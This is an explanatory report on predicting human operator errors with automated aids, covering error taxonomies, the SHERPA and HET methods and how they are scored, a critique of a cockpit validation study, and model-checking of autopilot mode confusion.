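# Predicting operator errors with automated decision aids before deployment: human error taxonomies and their record

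## How operator errors are predicted and how predictions are scored

Human error prediction is the practice of working out, from a description of a task and its equipment, which mistakes people are likely to make. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, devised many of its methods for nuclear and petrochemical plants and have since tried them on other equipment, including ticket machines. A decision aid is a system that alerts, advises or recommends while a person keeps the decision, such as a cockpit warning or a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. Errors with these aids are harder to predict because users can press the wrong button, as on any machine, but can also believe the aid when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Makers of decision aids would like to know whether they can use a list of known error types to predict how users will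 fail before anyone has used the aid.

European legislators have assumed that operator errors can be predicted before deployment, at least in part. The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and later to evaluate further risks using data gathered after the system goes on sale, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The Commission's *Article 14* page adds that suppliers must identify measures for human oversight before the sale, and must enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. For many such systems, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

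Stanton and Baber argue in *Error by design* that an analyst who knows the activity and the product can name the main types of error, even if anything can go wrong. The aim, they say, is to catch the most likely or most annoying errors rather than all of them.

### Error taxonomies

An error taxonomy is a list of the kinds of error people make, which analysts use to classify past errors or help predict new ones. The best-known comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* starts from what the person intended. A slip is a sound plan carried out wrongly, as when a physician means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the person acts as intended, but the plan is wrong. Reason divides mistakes into rule-based ones, as when a physician uses the wrong formula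 to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient, and knowledge-based ones, as when a junior doctor does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment. Violations are deliberate departures from a procedure, such as dismissing every alert unread because the clinic is running late. In Reason's account, failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

The terms "rule-based" and "knowledge-based" go back to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1983 described three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure in a familiar situation. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so people have to set an explicit goal and reason from a mental model of the system. Reason's slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and his two kinds of mistake belong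 to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels, as *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) describes.

Rasmussen's levels matter for decision aids because the same indication can prompt different kinds of thinking. He quotes an operator from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident who told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge by the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents the designers had anticipated. Users likewise learn to treat an alert as a cue for a rule, and may apply that rule in a case the designers had not anticipated.

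In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley published a broader classification, covering what people do with automation as a whole. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off, misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is neglect. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who operate it. Disuse commonly follows from needless alarms, whose number is easy to underestimate. If a dangerous condition occurs in one case in 1,000, an aid that detects it every time but also fires in 2% of healthy cases will produce about twenty needless alarms for every real one. Parasuraman and Riley cautioned that it is difficult to predict who will use automation and when, because influences such as trust and workload interact and individuals differ greatly.

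Automation bias is the form of misuse that matters most for decision aids. It means using an aid's output in place of one's own checking, so that the aid's misses and wrong advice carry over into the decision. Mosier and colleagues called it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Omission errors are failures to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. Commission errors are following the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information. (In general error lists, an "omission" is any step left out, with or without an aid.) In Skitka's laboratory task, students with an aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students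 without one missed 0.18.

Researchers can also measure automation bias by counting the correct first judgements that people reverse after wrong advice, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review. This count captures only commission errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the size of automation bias as varying by task, interface and accountability. A designer who knows about automation bias therefore has good reason to expect operators using a new aid to make both commission and omission errors, but very little basis for predicting how many.

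These taxonomies mix error modes with causes, which an analyst has to keep apart. An error mode is the visible form of an error, such as an omitted step or the right action on the wrong control. A cause lies in the person's memory, attention or understanding. Stanton and Baber describe this as the difference between what happened and why. Lists for practical use tend to cover only modes; the one in *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* includes "too early", "too late", "too much" and "too little". Anyone can check a task step against such a list without a theory of the mind. But one mode can have many causes. Reason traces an omission to any of four stages: the person never planned the act, forgot the intention, left the act out while carrying out the sequence, or failed to notice its absence afterwards. He infers from this that omissions should be the most common error, a rare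 case of a taxonomy being used to predict frequency, though only as a ranking. The cause affects which remedy will work, since an on-screen reminder helps someone who forgot the act but does much less for someone who never saw the need for it.

### From a task to a table of predicted errors

Most methods share a procedure that begins with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into goals, subtasks and single steps. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns a doctor when a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys and suggests a lower one. The goal is to prescribe a safe dose. The steps are to notice the alert, read the suggested dose, open the latest kidney result, compare it with the suggestion, and press "accept" or "dismiss".

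Next the analyst checks each step against every error mode on the list and keeps the credible errors. For pressing a button on a screen, the analyst rejects "too much", which makes no sense there, but keeps "right action on the wrong control" because the two buttons sit side by side. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequence, the point at which someone could still recover, a rating and a remedy. The ratings below, like the alert, are invented.

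| Step | Predicted error | Consequence | Recovery | Likelihood | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Step omitted: doctor signs the order without seeing it | Full dose goes to the pharmacy | Pharmacist's check | Medium | High | Hold the order until the doctor responds |
| Read the suggested dose | Misread: 0.5 mg taken for 5 mg | Tenfold overdose | Pharmacist's check | Low | High | Larger type, units spelled out |
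| Open the kidney result | Check omitted: doctor accepts the suggestion as it stands | A dose calculated from an old result goes through | None | High | Medium | Show the date of the result beside the dose |
| Press "accept" | Wrong control: doctor presses "dismiss" | The original dose stands | Immediate, if the final dose is on screen | Medium | High | Move the buttons apart |

Harris, Stanton and colleagues describe the six stages of SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, and its scale for likelihood in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*. An error is rated low if it hardly ever occurs, medium if it has occurred once or twice, and high if it occurs frequently. An aid that nobody has used yet has no error data, so the analyst has to borrow a rating from a similar product or guess.

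The table has a less obvious gap because every row assumes that an alert appeared. Omission errors from automation bias happen when the software shows no alert and the doctor assumes the prescription is safe. Analysts can apply error modes only to the steps in the task analysis, so they will miss these errors unless it includes the step "prescribe with no alert showing".

Analysts must also use judgement at every row. Stanton and Baber found that novices with SHERPA tend to be cautious and predict many more errors than occur, and they warn that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility. They argue that good predictions require knowledge of the domain as well as skill in the method.

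Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) supplements such a table with one whose rows cover failures of the equipment and the process as well as those of people. For the kidney alert, a row might list the failure (the software uses a three-week-old blood result), its effect (the suggested dose is too high) and its cause (a delayed link to the laboratory). In the common form, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to rank the risks, which gives the hospital an order for addressing them. The product is less exact than it looks, because 8 × 2 × 3 and 4 × 4 × 3 both equal 48 but describe quite different problems.

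Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out which cues, knowledge and strategies people use when they judge and decide. Analysts interview experts about difficult past cases, watch them at work, or ask them to think aloud. These methods can reveal knowledge that a task step like "compare the kidney result with the suggestion" leaves out. For example, an experienced pharmacist may know that the usual blood test overstates kidney function in a frail patient with little muscle. A designer who learns this can predict that less experienced users will accept a dose the pharmacist would question. Interviews can also supply the task breakdown itself. *Predicting Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, a study of suspected engine oil leaks, drew on pilots' accounts of how they would respond for its hierarchical task analysis.

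When a safety case needs a number, analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the human error probability, which is the chance that a person will fail at a defined action at each opportunity. Methods differ in how they calculate this probability. Analysts raise or lower it for performance-shaping factors such as time pressure or a poor display. If they put the chance of wrongly dismissing a valid kidney alert at 1 in 100, and doctors see 5,000 valid alerts a year, the hospital should expect about 50 such dismissals. Rasmussen complained in 1983 that the pressing need for prediction had led to "premature attempts" to quantify human performance. Harris and colleagues caution that the overall probability comes out too low if the analyst has failed to identify some of the errors.

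### Scoring a prediction

To score a set of predictions, researchers borrow a grid from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell signals from noise. Each possible error falls into one of four cells. A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and users made. A miss is one that users made and the analyst did not predict. If the analyst predicted an error and nobody made it, that is a false alarm, and if the analyst left it out and nobody made it, a correct rejection. With H, M, FA and CR for the four counts, the sensitivity index is

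SI = [H/(H + M) + 1 − FA/(FA + CR)] / 2

or the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect analyst scores 1.

Suppose the kidney alert allows 40 possible errors and doctors make 10 of them. An analyst predicts 12 errors, of which 8 occur, giving 8 hits, 2 misses, 4 false alarms and 26 correct rejections. The hit rate is 0.80, the false-alarm rate is 4/30, or 0.13, and the index is 0.83. An analyst who predicted all 40 would have a hit rate of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1, and would score 0.5. Predicting no errors also scores 0.5, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

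So indiscriminate prediction lowers an analyst's score on the index, whereas it would raise a bare count of hits. The index does not measure what share of the predictions came true. Two of the analysts whom Harris and colleagues tested both scored 0.76 on their second attempt, but one got 98 of 214 predictions right (46%) and the other got 71 of 113 right (63%). A design team with money to fix only some of the predicted problems would much prefer the second analyst's list. A regulator worried about unforeseen errors might prefer the first analyst's list, which missed 6 errors, compared with 33 for the second.

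Correct rejections are a bigger problem because no one observes them. Stanton and Baber calculate them by subtracting the other three counts from a "theoretical maximum" of possible errors, which depends on how many errors the researcher lists. If the list of 40 errors above grew by 160 far-fetched ones that the analyst did not predict and no doctor made, the index would rise from 0.83 to 0.89 even though the forecast had not changed. Scores from studies with different lists are therefore hard to compare.

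The index also treats an error that one doctor made once like an error that every doctor makes daily, so a high score is evidence about kinds of error, not their frequency. A predicted error that is scored as a false alarm may also just not have happened yet. Stanton and Baber cite a study of over 300 uses of a ticket machine in which 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 uses and no new types appeared after 75. A short observation period may therefore be enough for ticket machines, but errors that depend on a rare failure of an otherwise reliable aid could take far longer to appear.

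### Three kinds of test

A good score is weaker evidence if the analyst could have known which errors occurred. The easiest test is retrospective, where researchers take a recorded accident or error and ask whether the method would have found it. Harris and colleagues mention one such test on aviation accidents, in which SHERPA did well. But an analyst who knows the outcome will almost inevitably find the relevant step credible, and a study that looks only at known errors cannot count false alarms.

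Comparing predictions with the errors people make on a product already in use is a harder test, because the analyst has to commit to a whole list. Stanton and Baber had three groups of 36 students predict errors at a chocolate vending machine, then checked the predictions against 75 observed purchases, in which buyers made nine types of error. One group had only general training in human error. The other two used either SHERPA or Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), in which the analyst pairs the user's steps with the machine's states and looks for moves that the machine allows but the task does not call for. Both of these groups had more hits and fewer misses than the first, and the SHERPA group had more false alarms than the TAFEI group. This is decent evidence that a structured method helps, but weaker evidence that analysts can predict errors before a product is in use, since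 all the students already knew the machine and could draw on their own mistakes with it.

In a blind prediction, the analyst fixes the forecast before knowing the outcome, which may lie in the future or be withheld by other researchers. Only this test matches the position of someone about to release a new aid, provided the analyst has not learned the answer from a near-identical product. Salmon, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, make a related distinction between concurrent validity, which concerns present performance, and predictive validity, which concerns future performance. The seven researchers disagreed about whether accurate prediction is possible for whole organisations and other complex systems. Two said it is not. Read thought that classes of behaviour could be foreseen but not a specific act at a specific time, and Stanton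 held that prediction is easier when the system is simpler and the prediction is narrower.

Even a blind prediction may never be tested, because people usually predict errors in order to change the design. In the 1940s the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that B-17 pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two controls were identical and side by side. He attached a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021, *State of science*). Chapanis could point to the earlier crashes as evidence that he was right. If someone had foreseen the confusion and changed the levers before the first flight, no pilot would have made the error, and the prediction would have been scored as a false alarm, the same as one that was simply wrong.

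Researchers can still score a prediction that led to a design change by testing the original design in a simulator or by running the old and new versions side by side, but both cost money that a manufacturer has little reason to spend on a fault it has already fixed. Without such tests, researchers can score only the predictions that nobody acted on, which are likely to include many that the designers thought improbable or harmless.

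## Autopilot landings: predicted pilot errors against pilots' reports

In 2005, Harris and colleagues asked eight novice analysts to predict pilots' errors during an automatic landing and compared the predictions with the reports of 46 pilots. The airliner was already in service, so its pilots could report the mistakes that the cockpit still led them to make.

In an automatic landing, the autopilot follows one radio beam, the localiser, to line the aircraft up with the runway, and another, the glideslope, to descend at the right angle. The crew enter speeds, heights and headings on a panel, the Flight Control Unit, select the autopilot's functions, and check that it is doing what they intended. The autopilot is not strictly a decision aid, because it acts by itself once the crew have set it. The results are still relevant to decision aids, whose users also spend much of their time entering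 values, reading displays and checking a machine's output.

Harris and colleagues wanted a method that regulators could use when approving cockpits. After accidents to highly automated airliners at Nagoya, Cali and Strasbourg, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study of cockpit design. In 1996 the study recommended that the FAA require an evaluation of how much a new cockpit encourages crew errors. Test pilots and design engineers with no background in human factors would have to be able to use any such method, so it was fair to test it with novices. The researchers asked only which errors pilots would make, not how often. The industry distrusted error probabilities, and FAA guidance suggested that nobody could estimate them reliably for aircrew.

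### How SHERPA and the Human Error Template work

An analyst using SHERPA assigns each bottom-level step of the task analysis to one of five classes of behaviour, then considers only the error modes for that class.

| Class | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right operation on wrong object; wrong operation on right object; wrong operation on wrong object; omitted; incomplete |
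| Retrieval | Reading a value from a screen | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Checking | Making a check that a procedure calls for | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object |
| Selection | Choosing between alternatives | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Communication | Talking to another person | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |

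One step in the landing is to dial in a new airspeed. Turning a knob is an action, so the analyst goes through the ten action modes and asks whether a pilot could plausibly make each error here. Harris and colleagues print two of the resulting rows:

| Error mode | What the pilot does | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Criticality | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Turns the speed knob the wrong way | Aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down | At an earlier step in the speed task | Medium | Medium | Clearer label; a sound for increase or decrease |
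| Wrong object | Dials the speed with the heading knob | Autopilot tries to turn to a heading equal to the speed, and the aircraft leaves the glideslope | Immediate | Medium | High | Better label; knobs further apart |

The prediction in the second row is useful because it identifies the two controls a pilot might confuse and what the aircraft would do next, and suggests a change a designer could make.

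Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, introduced a method made for cockpits. HET drops the five classes, and the analyst checks every step against the same 12 modes. The pilot may fail to do the task, do it incompletely, do it in the wrong direction, do the wrong task, repeat it, or do it on the wrong control. The pilot may also act too early, too late, too much or too little, or misread information. The twelfth mode is "other". For each credible error, the analyst describes the outcome and rates its likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. If both ratings are high, that part of the interface fails; otherwise it passes.

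The speed and heading knobs would pass under the ratings in the table above, because the analyst rated the probability of confusing them as only medium. The pilots' answers cast doubt on that rating.

### Earlier tests on ticket and vending machines

Before the cockpit study, researchers had tested SHERPA mainly on simpler equipment. *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology* (Baber and Stanton, 1996) compared expert predictions with errors at ticket machines on the London Underground. SHERPA predicted 12 of the 15 error types that the researchers associated with buying a ticket, and people made nine of those 12. The rival method TAFEI predicted ten, and people made all ten, so SHERPA must have missed at least one error that TAFEI predicted. Predicting errors took far less time than watching passengers, but the study used only two analysts, both experts in the methods.

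Stanton and Baber's *Validating TAFEI* reports that novices using SHERPA in the vending-machine tests averaged 15.4 false alarms each, a rate of about 20%, while students using TAFEI averaged 1.5, a rate of about 3%. The SHERPA students still scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on the sensitivity index. The TAFEI students improved when they repeated the exercise a week later, but the researchers had by then shown them the errors that buyers had made, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well they would do on a machine they had not studied.

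Even the number of observed errors is uncertain. In 2002, Stanton and Baber reported nine types of error in 75 purchases, but a later paper of theirs reported 11 in what appear to be the same purchases. The TAFEI students averaged 4.3 hits on their first attempt, which is 48% of nine but 39% of 11. How similar errors are grouped can therefore change a method's hit rate by about nine percentage points.

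Stanton and Baber doubted that a novice could successfully analyse a complex system, because the analyst must know the domain and have mastered the technique. The cockpit study tested this.

### Eight novices and 46 pilots

The eight analysts were graduate engineers from outside the aerospace industry and human factors. They learned SHERPA on non-aviation examples, including a task in a car. The researchers then gave them photographs of the controls, a demonstration on Microsoft's flight simulator, and a finished task analysis that divided an automatic approach and landing at New Orleans into 22 subtasks. Each analyst predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart.

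Separately, the researchers sent a 70-question questionnaire about the cockpit interface to pilots of the same aircraft type at three British airlines. For each error, pilots said whether they had ever made it and whether they knew of a colleague who had. The 46 who replied in time had flown an average of 6,832 hours, including 1,185 on this type. Between them they reported 57 types of error.

The analysts could not have copied the pilots' answers, and they had not flown the aircraft, so unlike the vending-machine students they had no mistakes of their own to remember. But they were predicting errors in a finished cockpit with an established procedure, and pilots had already been making these errors for some time. A design team working on a new aircraft would have less information.

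Harris and colleagues report one set of counts for the eight analysts pooled and another for each analyst alone.

| Predictions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight analysts pooled | 52 | 5 | 4 | 179 | 0.95 |
| Analyst 1, first attempt | 71 | 32 | 66 | 203 | 0.72 |
| Analyst 4, second attempt | 98 | 6 | 116 | 153 | 0.76 |

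The pooled predictions had a hit rate of 0.91 (52/57) and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 (4/183), which gives an index of about 0.95. Individual analysts averaged 0.68 on their first attempt and 0.71 on their second.

The individual scores are respectable. Pilots had reported 71 of the 137 errors that analyst 1 predicted, or about half, whereas random picks from the same list of possible errors would have been right 28% of the time. The novices had therefore learned something useful about where pilots go wrong. However, a design team using analyst 1's predictions would also have been given 66 errors that no pilot had reported.

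The predictions also varied between analysts and over time. On the first attempt, the analysts' hits ranged from 38 to 83. Analyst 1 had 71 hits on that attempt but only 51 four weeks later, using the same method on the same landing. The correlation between the two sessions was about 0.7, which Harris and colleagues call moderate. Differences this large are a good reason to use several analysts, and Harris and colleagues thought a regulator was unlikely ever to rely on just one.

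### Why the pooled score is too good

Pooling several analysts' predictions should raise the number of hits, because one analyst will notice an error that another overlooked, but it should also raise the number of false alarms. Harris and colleagues counted an error as predicted if at least one analyst had named it. Under that rule, the pooled list contains every false alarm that any analyst raised. Analyst 4 alone raised 116 false alarms on the second attempt, yet the pooled count of false alarms is four.

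The two sets of scores must therefore rest on different lists of errors. The pooled counts add up to 240 possible errors, of which pilots reported 57. Most of the individual counts add up to 373, of which pilots reported 104. Harris and colleagues do not explain the difference. (One analyst's first-attempt counts add up to 493, probably through a slip in arithmetic, but correcting it would move the average index only from 0.68 to 0.69.)

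The individual counts also limit how high the pooled predictions could have scored. If the researchers had scored the pooled second-attempt predictions on the longer list, the false-alarm rate would have been at least 116/269, or 0.43. Even if the eight analysts had together found all 104 reported errors, the index could not have exceeded 0.78, barely above the 0.76 that the best analysts reached alone. The same calculation for the first attempt gives a maximum of 0.84. Most of the apparent rise from about 0.7 to 0.95 must therefore come from the change of list.

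The individual figures are a much better guide to SHERPA's accuracy than the pooled figure, which makes the method look almost perfect. A design team could also pool more strictly, for example by keeping only the errors that at least three of the eight analysts predicted. That would remove many false alarms but also lose the errors that only one perceptive analyst had noticed.

### Predictions and reports from one task analysis

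The questionnaire was also biased in the method's favour. Harris and colleagues based it on a list of errors that could occur at the steps of their task analysis, and the analysts made their predictions from a task analysis of the same landing by the same researchers. Errors that the task analysis left out were therefore likely to be missing from both the predictions and the "observed" errors.

Suppose pilots often misunderstood why the autopilot had levelled off early. If no step in the task analysis involved understanding the autopilot's behaviour, an analyst would have nowhere to enter this error. The questionnaire might not cover it either. Unless a pilot volunteered it, the error would then not be counted as a miss, and the hit rate would be too high.

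As precautions, Harris and colleagues added errors they had seen during flights on the aircraft or heard about in interviews with its pilots, and they left space on the form for pilots to describe others. These additions make the test more independent, but pilots filling in a long form are much more likely to tick "yes" to a question than to write down an unlisted error.

The standard for a reported error was also low, because an error counted if a single pilot had ever made it or knew of someone who had. For example, none of the 46 pilots had moved the flap lever when they meant to apply the speed brake, but three knew of a colleague who had. With 46 experienced pilots reporting their own and their colleagues' errors, almost any plausible slip is likely to have happened to somebody. The pilots reported 57 types of error, equivalent to about four-fifths of the 70 questions, though some types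 came from the written comments. So an analyst who just named plausible errors would have scored many hits.

A stronger test would have used errors recorded independently of the task analysis, for example by filming crews in a simulator. Harris and colleagues explain that they used a questionnaire because accident and incident reports did not contain enough detail about small errors at the controls. This was reasonable at the time, but the study is therefore stronger evidence that SHERPA finds errors pilots will recognise than that it finds most of the errors they make.

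### How often the errors happened

The index treats all reported errors alike, but the pilots' answers show how much they differed.

| Error | Pilots who had made it | Pilots who knew of someone else making it |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| Set the wrong barometric pressure | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Turned the speed knob the wrong way | 39.1% | 37.0% |
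| Failed to monitor the glideslope, and found the aircraft had not intercepted it | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| Forgot to lower the landing gear until reminded | 19.6% | 37.0% |
| Misread the flap position | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Pilots confusing the knobs is the study's best case for error prediction. The SHERPA analysis predicted this error, which 36 of the 46 pilots reported making, and its suggested remedy was to move the knobs apart. A manufacturer could have acted on that prediction before building the first aircraft.

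The predictions of frequency were less helpful. In the printed extract, turning the wrong knob and turning the right knob the wrong way both have a "medium" probability, which SHERPA defines as having occurred once or twice, yet twice as many pilots had made the first error as the second. Under HET's rule, an interface fails on an error with high criticality if the analyst rates the error's likelihood high, but passes if the rating is medium. The analyst's guess about frequency could therefore determine whether the manufacturer had to change the cockpit, even though these studies tested only predictions of which kinds of error would occur.

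The percentages show how many pilots had made an error at least once in their time on the aircraft, not how often the error occurred. If a slip had the same 1-in-200 chance of happening on every landing, about 78% of pilots would make it at least once in 300 landings. "Medium" may therefore have described a single pilot's experience fairly but been seriously wrong for an airline that makes thousands of landings a year. To tell a designer how often pilots confuse the knobs, researchers would have needed to count the landings as well as the errors.

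Pilots can also report only the errors they noticed. A pilot who turns the wrong knob sees the aircraft start to turn, but one who forgets to check that the approach mode is active may never notice the mistake when the mode is already on. In the survey, 28.3% said they had failed to make this check, and the true figure could well be higher. This is a particular problem for decision aids, because a user who accepts correct advice without checking it gets no sign of having made an error.

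### HET against three other methods

Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006) compared predicted errors with those that pilots had reported making during an approach and landing. They reported that HET outperformed SHERPA, HEIST (the Human Error In Systems Tool) and Human Error HAZOP, which is adapted from the hazard and operability studies used in chemical plants. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) compared HET with three contemporary methods on an approach and landing task, and again found it the most accurate of the four.

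These results suggest that a method made for cockpits can predict pilot errors better than methods borrowed from other industries. However, the eight researchers who tested HET in both papers had also introduced it, so the results are not independent evidence.

The 2009 study also pooled predictions across analysts and methods. Stanton and colleagues concluded that pooling did better than three of the methods but not better than the fourth, HET. They still recommended using several methods and several analysts. If pooling could make predictions almost perfect, as the 2005 study's figure of 0.95 suggests, it would be surprising for any single method to match it. HET did match it, which is another reason to distrust the 2005 figure.

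### The cost of false alarms

Harris and colleagues argued that in a safety-critical industry, a rise in false alarms is "perfectly acceptable" if hits rise with it, because hits are what really matter. This argument is strong when an error could lead to a crash and checking a prediction takes an engineer an hour. A predicted error that no pilot has reported may also be real but rare.

Between the first and second attempts, the eight analysts gained 64 hits in total and added 64 false alarms, so each additional prediction was about as likely to be unsupported as to be right. Someone has to consider the consequences of every prediction and decide on a remedy, which can itself do harm. For the speed knob, a remedy proposed in the SHERPA analysis was a sound to tell the pilot whether the speed was going up or down. That might be sensible for one knob, but if every predicted error had its own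 sound, pilots would find it harder to notice a real warning.

Treating false alarms as possible future errors also makes a forecast hard to refute, because only misses can then count against the method. An analyst could improve the result by predicting every possible error. To avoid this, researchers would have to state in advance how many flights they will observe before they accept that an error does not occur.

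### Later tests

Later research gives some support to pooling. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode studied a method for finding risks across a whole work system, including those that emerge when tasks affect one another. Individual participants performed poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. A subject-matter expert also judged that some of the false alarms might be credible risks. The researchers measured validity against an expert analysis that two of them had written, rather than against actual errors or accidents. Agreement with that analysis shows that people can learn to apply the method as its developers do, but it is much weaker evidence about what will go wrong, because the experts may be mistaken too.

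Researchers have continued to use SHERPA to generate ideas for new cockpit designs. *Predicting Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* identified 108 possible errors in handling a suspected engine oil leak, most commonly retrieving the wrong information about the engine, and proposed remedies. *Predicting and mitigating failures on the flight deck*, by Banks, Allison and colleagues, examined engine damage from bird strikes. Such events are rare, so collecting enough real errors to test the predictions would take a long time, and a simulator would be the practical alternative.

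The shortage of tests extends beyond aviation. Salmon and colleagues list the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the long-standing problems with methods for analysing whole work systems. *Making ergonomics accountable* (2022), a review of how specialists evaluate their methods, credits Neville Stanton with raising the issue but concludes that there is "still much to do". Stanton took part in most of the tests described here, so much of the evidence for these methods comes from one group of researchers.

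### What a normal landing leaves out

The landing at New Orleans was routine, with no instrument failures and no unusual procedures in the task analysis. The study therefore tested predictions about how pilots operate a working autopilot, not about what they do when it is wrong.

This omission is serious for a decision aid. Some of the reported errors resemble over-reliance, such as failing to monitor the glideslope or to check that a mode is active. SHERPA has an error mode for omitted checks, so an analyst can predict these errors if the task analysis includes the check. But whether a crew would notice a false reading, or follow a wrong but plausible instruction, depends on what they expect and what else they can see. The study did not measure how well an analyst could predict that.

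In the same survey, four of the 46 pilots (8.7%) said they had mistaken flight-path-angle mode for vertical-speed mode, or the reverse, during a descent, and 13% knew of someone else who had. SHERPA can record that a pilot pressed the wrong button or omitted a check. To predict when a pilot will act on a mistaken belief about the mode, an analyst also needs to describe what the autopilot is doing and what the pilot believes it is doing.

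## Autopilot modes: finding confusion by modelling the machine and the pilot's understanding

A mode error is an action that is wrong in the automation's current state but would be right in another. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode.

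Step-by-step methods such as SHERPA and HET can easily miss these errors, because the action fits the task. Suppose the step is "turn the wheel to climb faster", and the pilot turns the right wheel the right way by the right amount. An analyst could classify this as "mistimed", but only after working out that the autopilot had just changed state and that the wheel now had a different effect.

In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route and switches between modes along the way. Their survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots produced 28 reports about mode changes the pilots had not commanded. They then put 20 pilots in a simulator and asked them, just before take-off, how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back,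 then use reverse thrust and the brakes. That is correct when the pilot controls the throttles, but below 64 knots the automatic system would push them forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Most of these pilots handled routine tasks without difficulty, so an ordinary competence check would not have revealed this gap in their knowledge.

### Comparing two state machines

A state machine describes a system as a set of states, with rules for which events move it from one state to another. An analyst looking for mode errors writes one state machine for the automation and a second, simpler one for the user's understanding of it, called a mental model. A program called a model checker then works through every possible sequence of events and reports any after which the two no longer match.

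A decision aid, like an autopilot, can change state without its user noticing. Suppose the software behind the invented kidney alert stops checking doses when the patient's latest kidney result is more than a week old. The screen looks the same either way, and the doctor believes the software checks every order.

| Event | Software | Doctor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Checking doses | Software is checking doses |
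| Kidney result becomes a week old | Not checking | Software is checking doses |
| Doctor orders too high a dose | Shows no alert | No alert, so the dose is safe |

The two machines no longer match after the first event, and this mismatch leads to an overdose when the second event occurs. Signing an order when no alert appears is right in the first state but wrong in the second. A designer could add the message "doses not checked" and run the program again with the doctor modelled as reading it.

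The user's model can be much simpler than the machine without causing trouble. The doctor does not need to know how the software calculates a dose, for example. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, call a user's model adequate if it always lets the user carry out the specified task without ambiguity. The analyst therefore has to decide which outcomes matter before starting the search.

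### The MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

Everett Palmer described the best-known test case in 1995. It comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to stop the climb there.

Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to climb faster. The autopilot left the levelling-off mode and followed the new setting, but with capture disarmed, nothing would stop the climb at the target altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its target. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

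Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, reduced the autopilot to two variables. One was its current mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold), and the other was whether capture was armed. He gave the pilot a single belief, whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this mental model, arming capture makes the belief true, and it stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels. The program had to check that, in every state it could reach,

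pilot expects capture = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off)

It found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

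The third row passes the check because the aircraft will still level off. The fourth row fails, and it describes essentially what happened to the captain.

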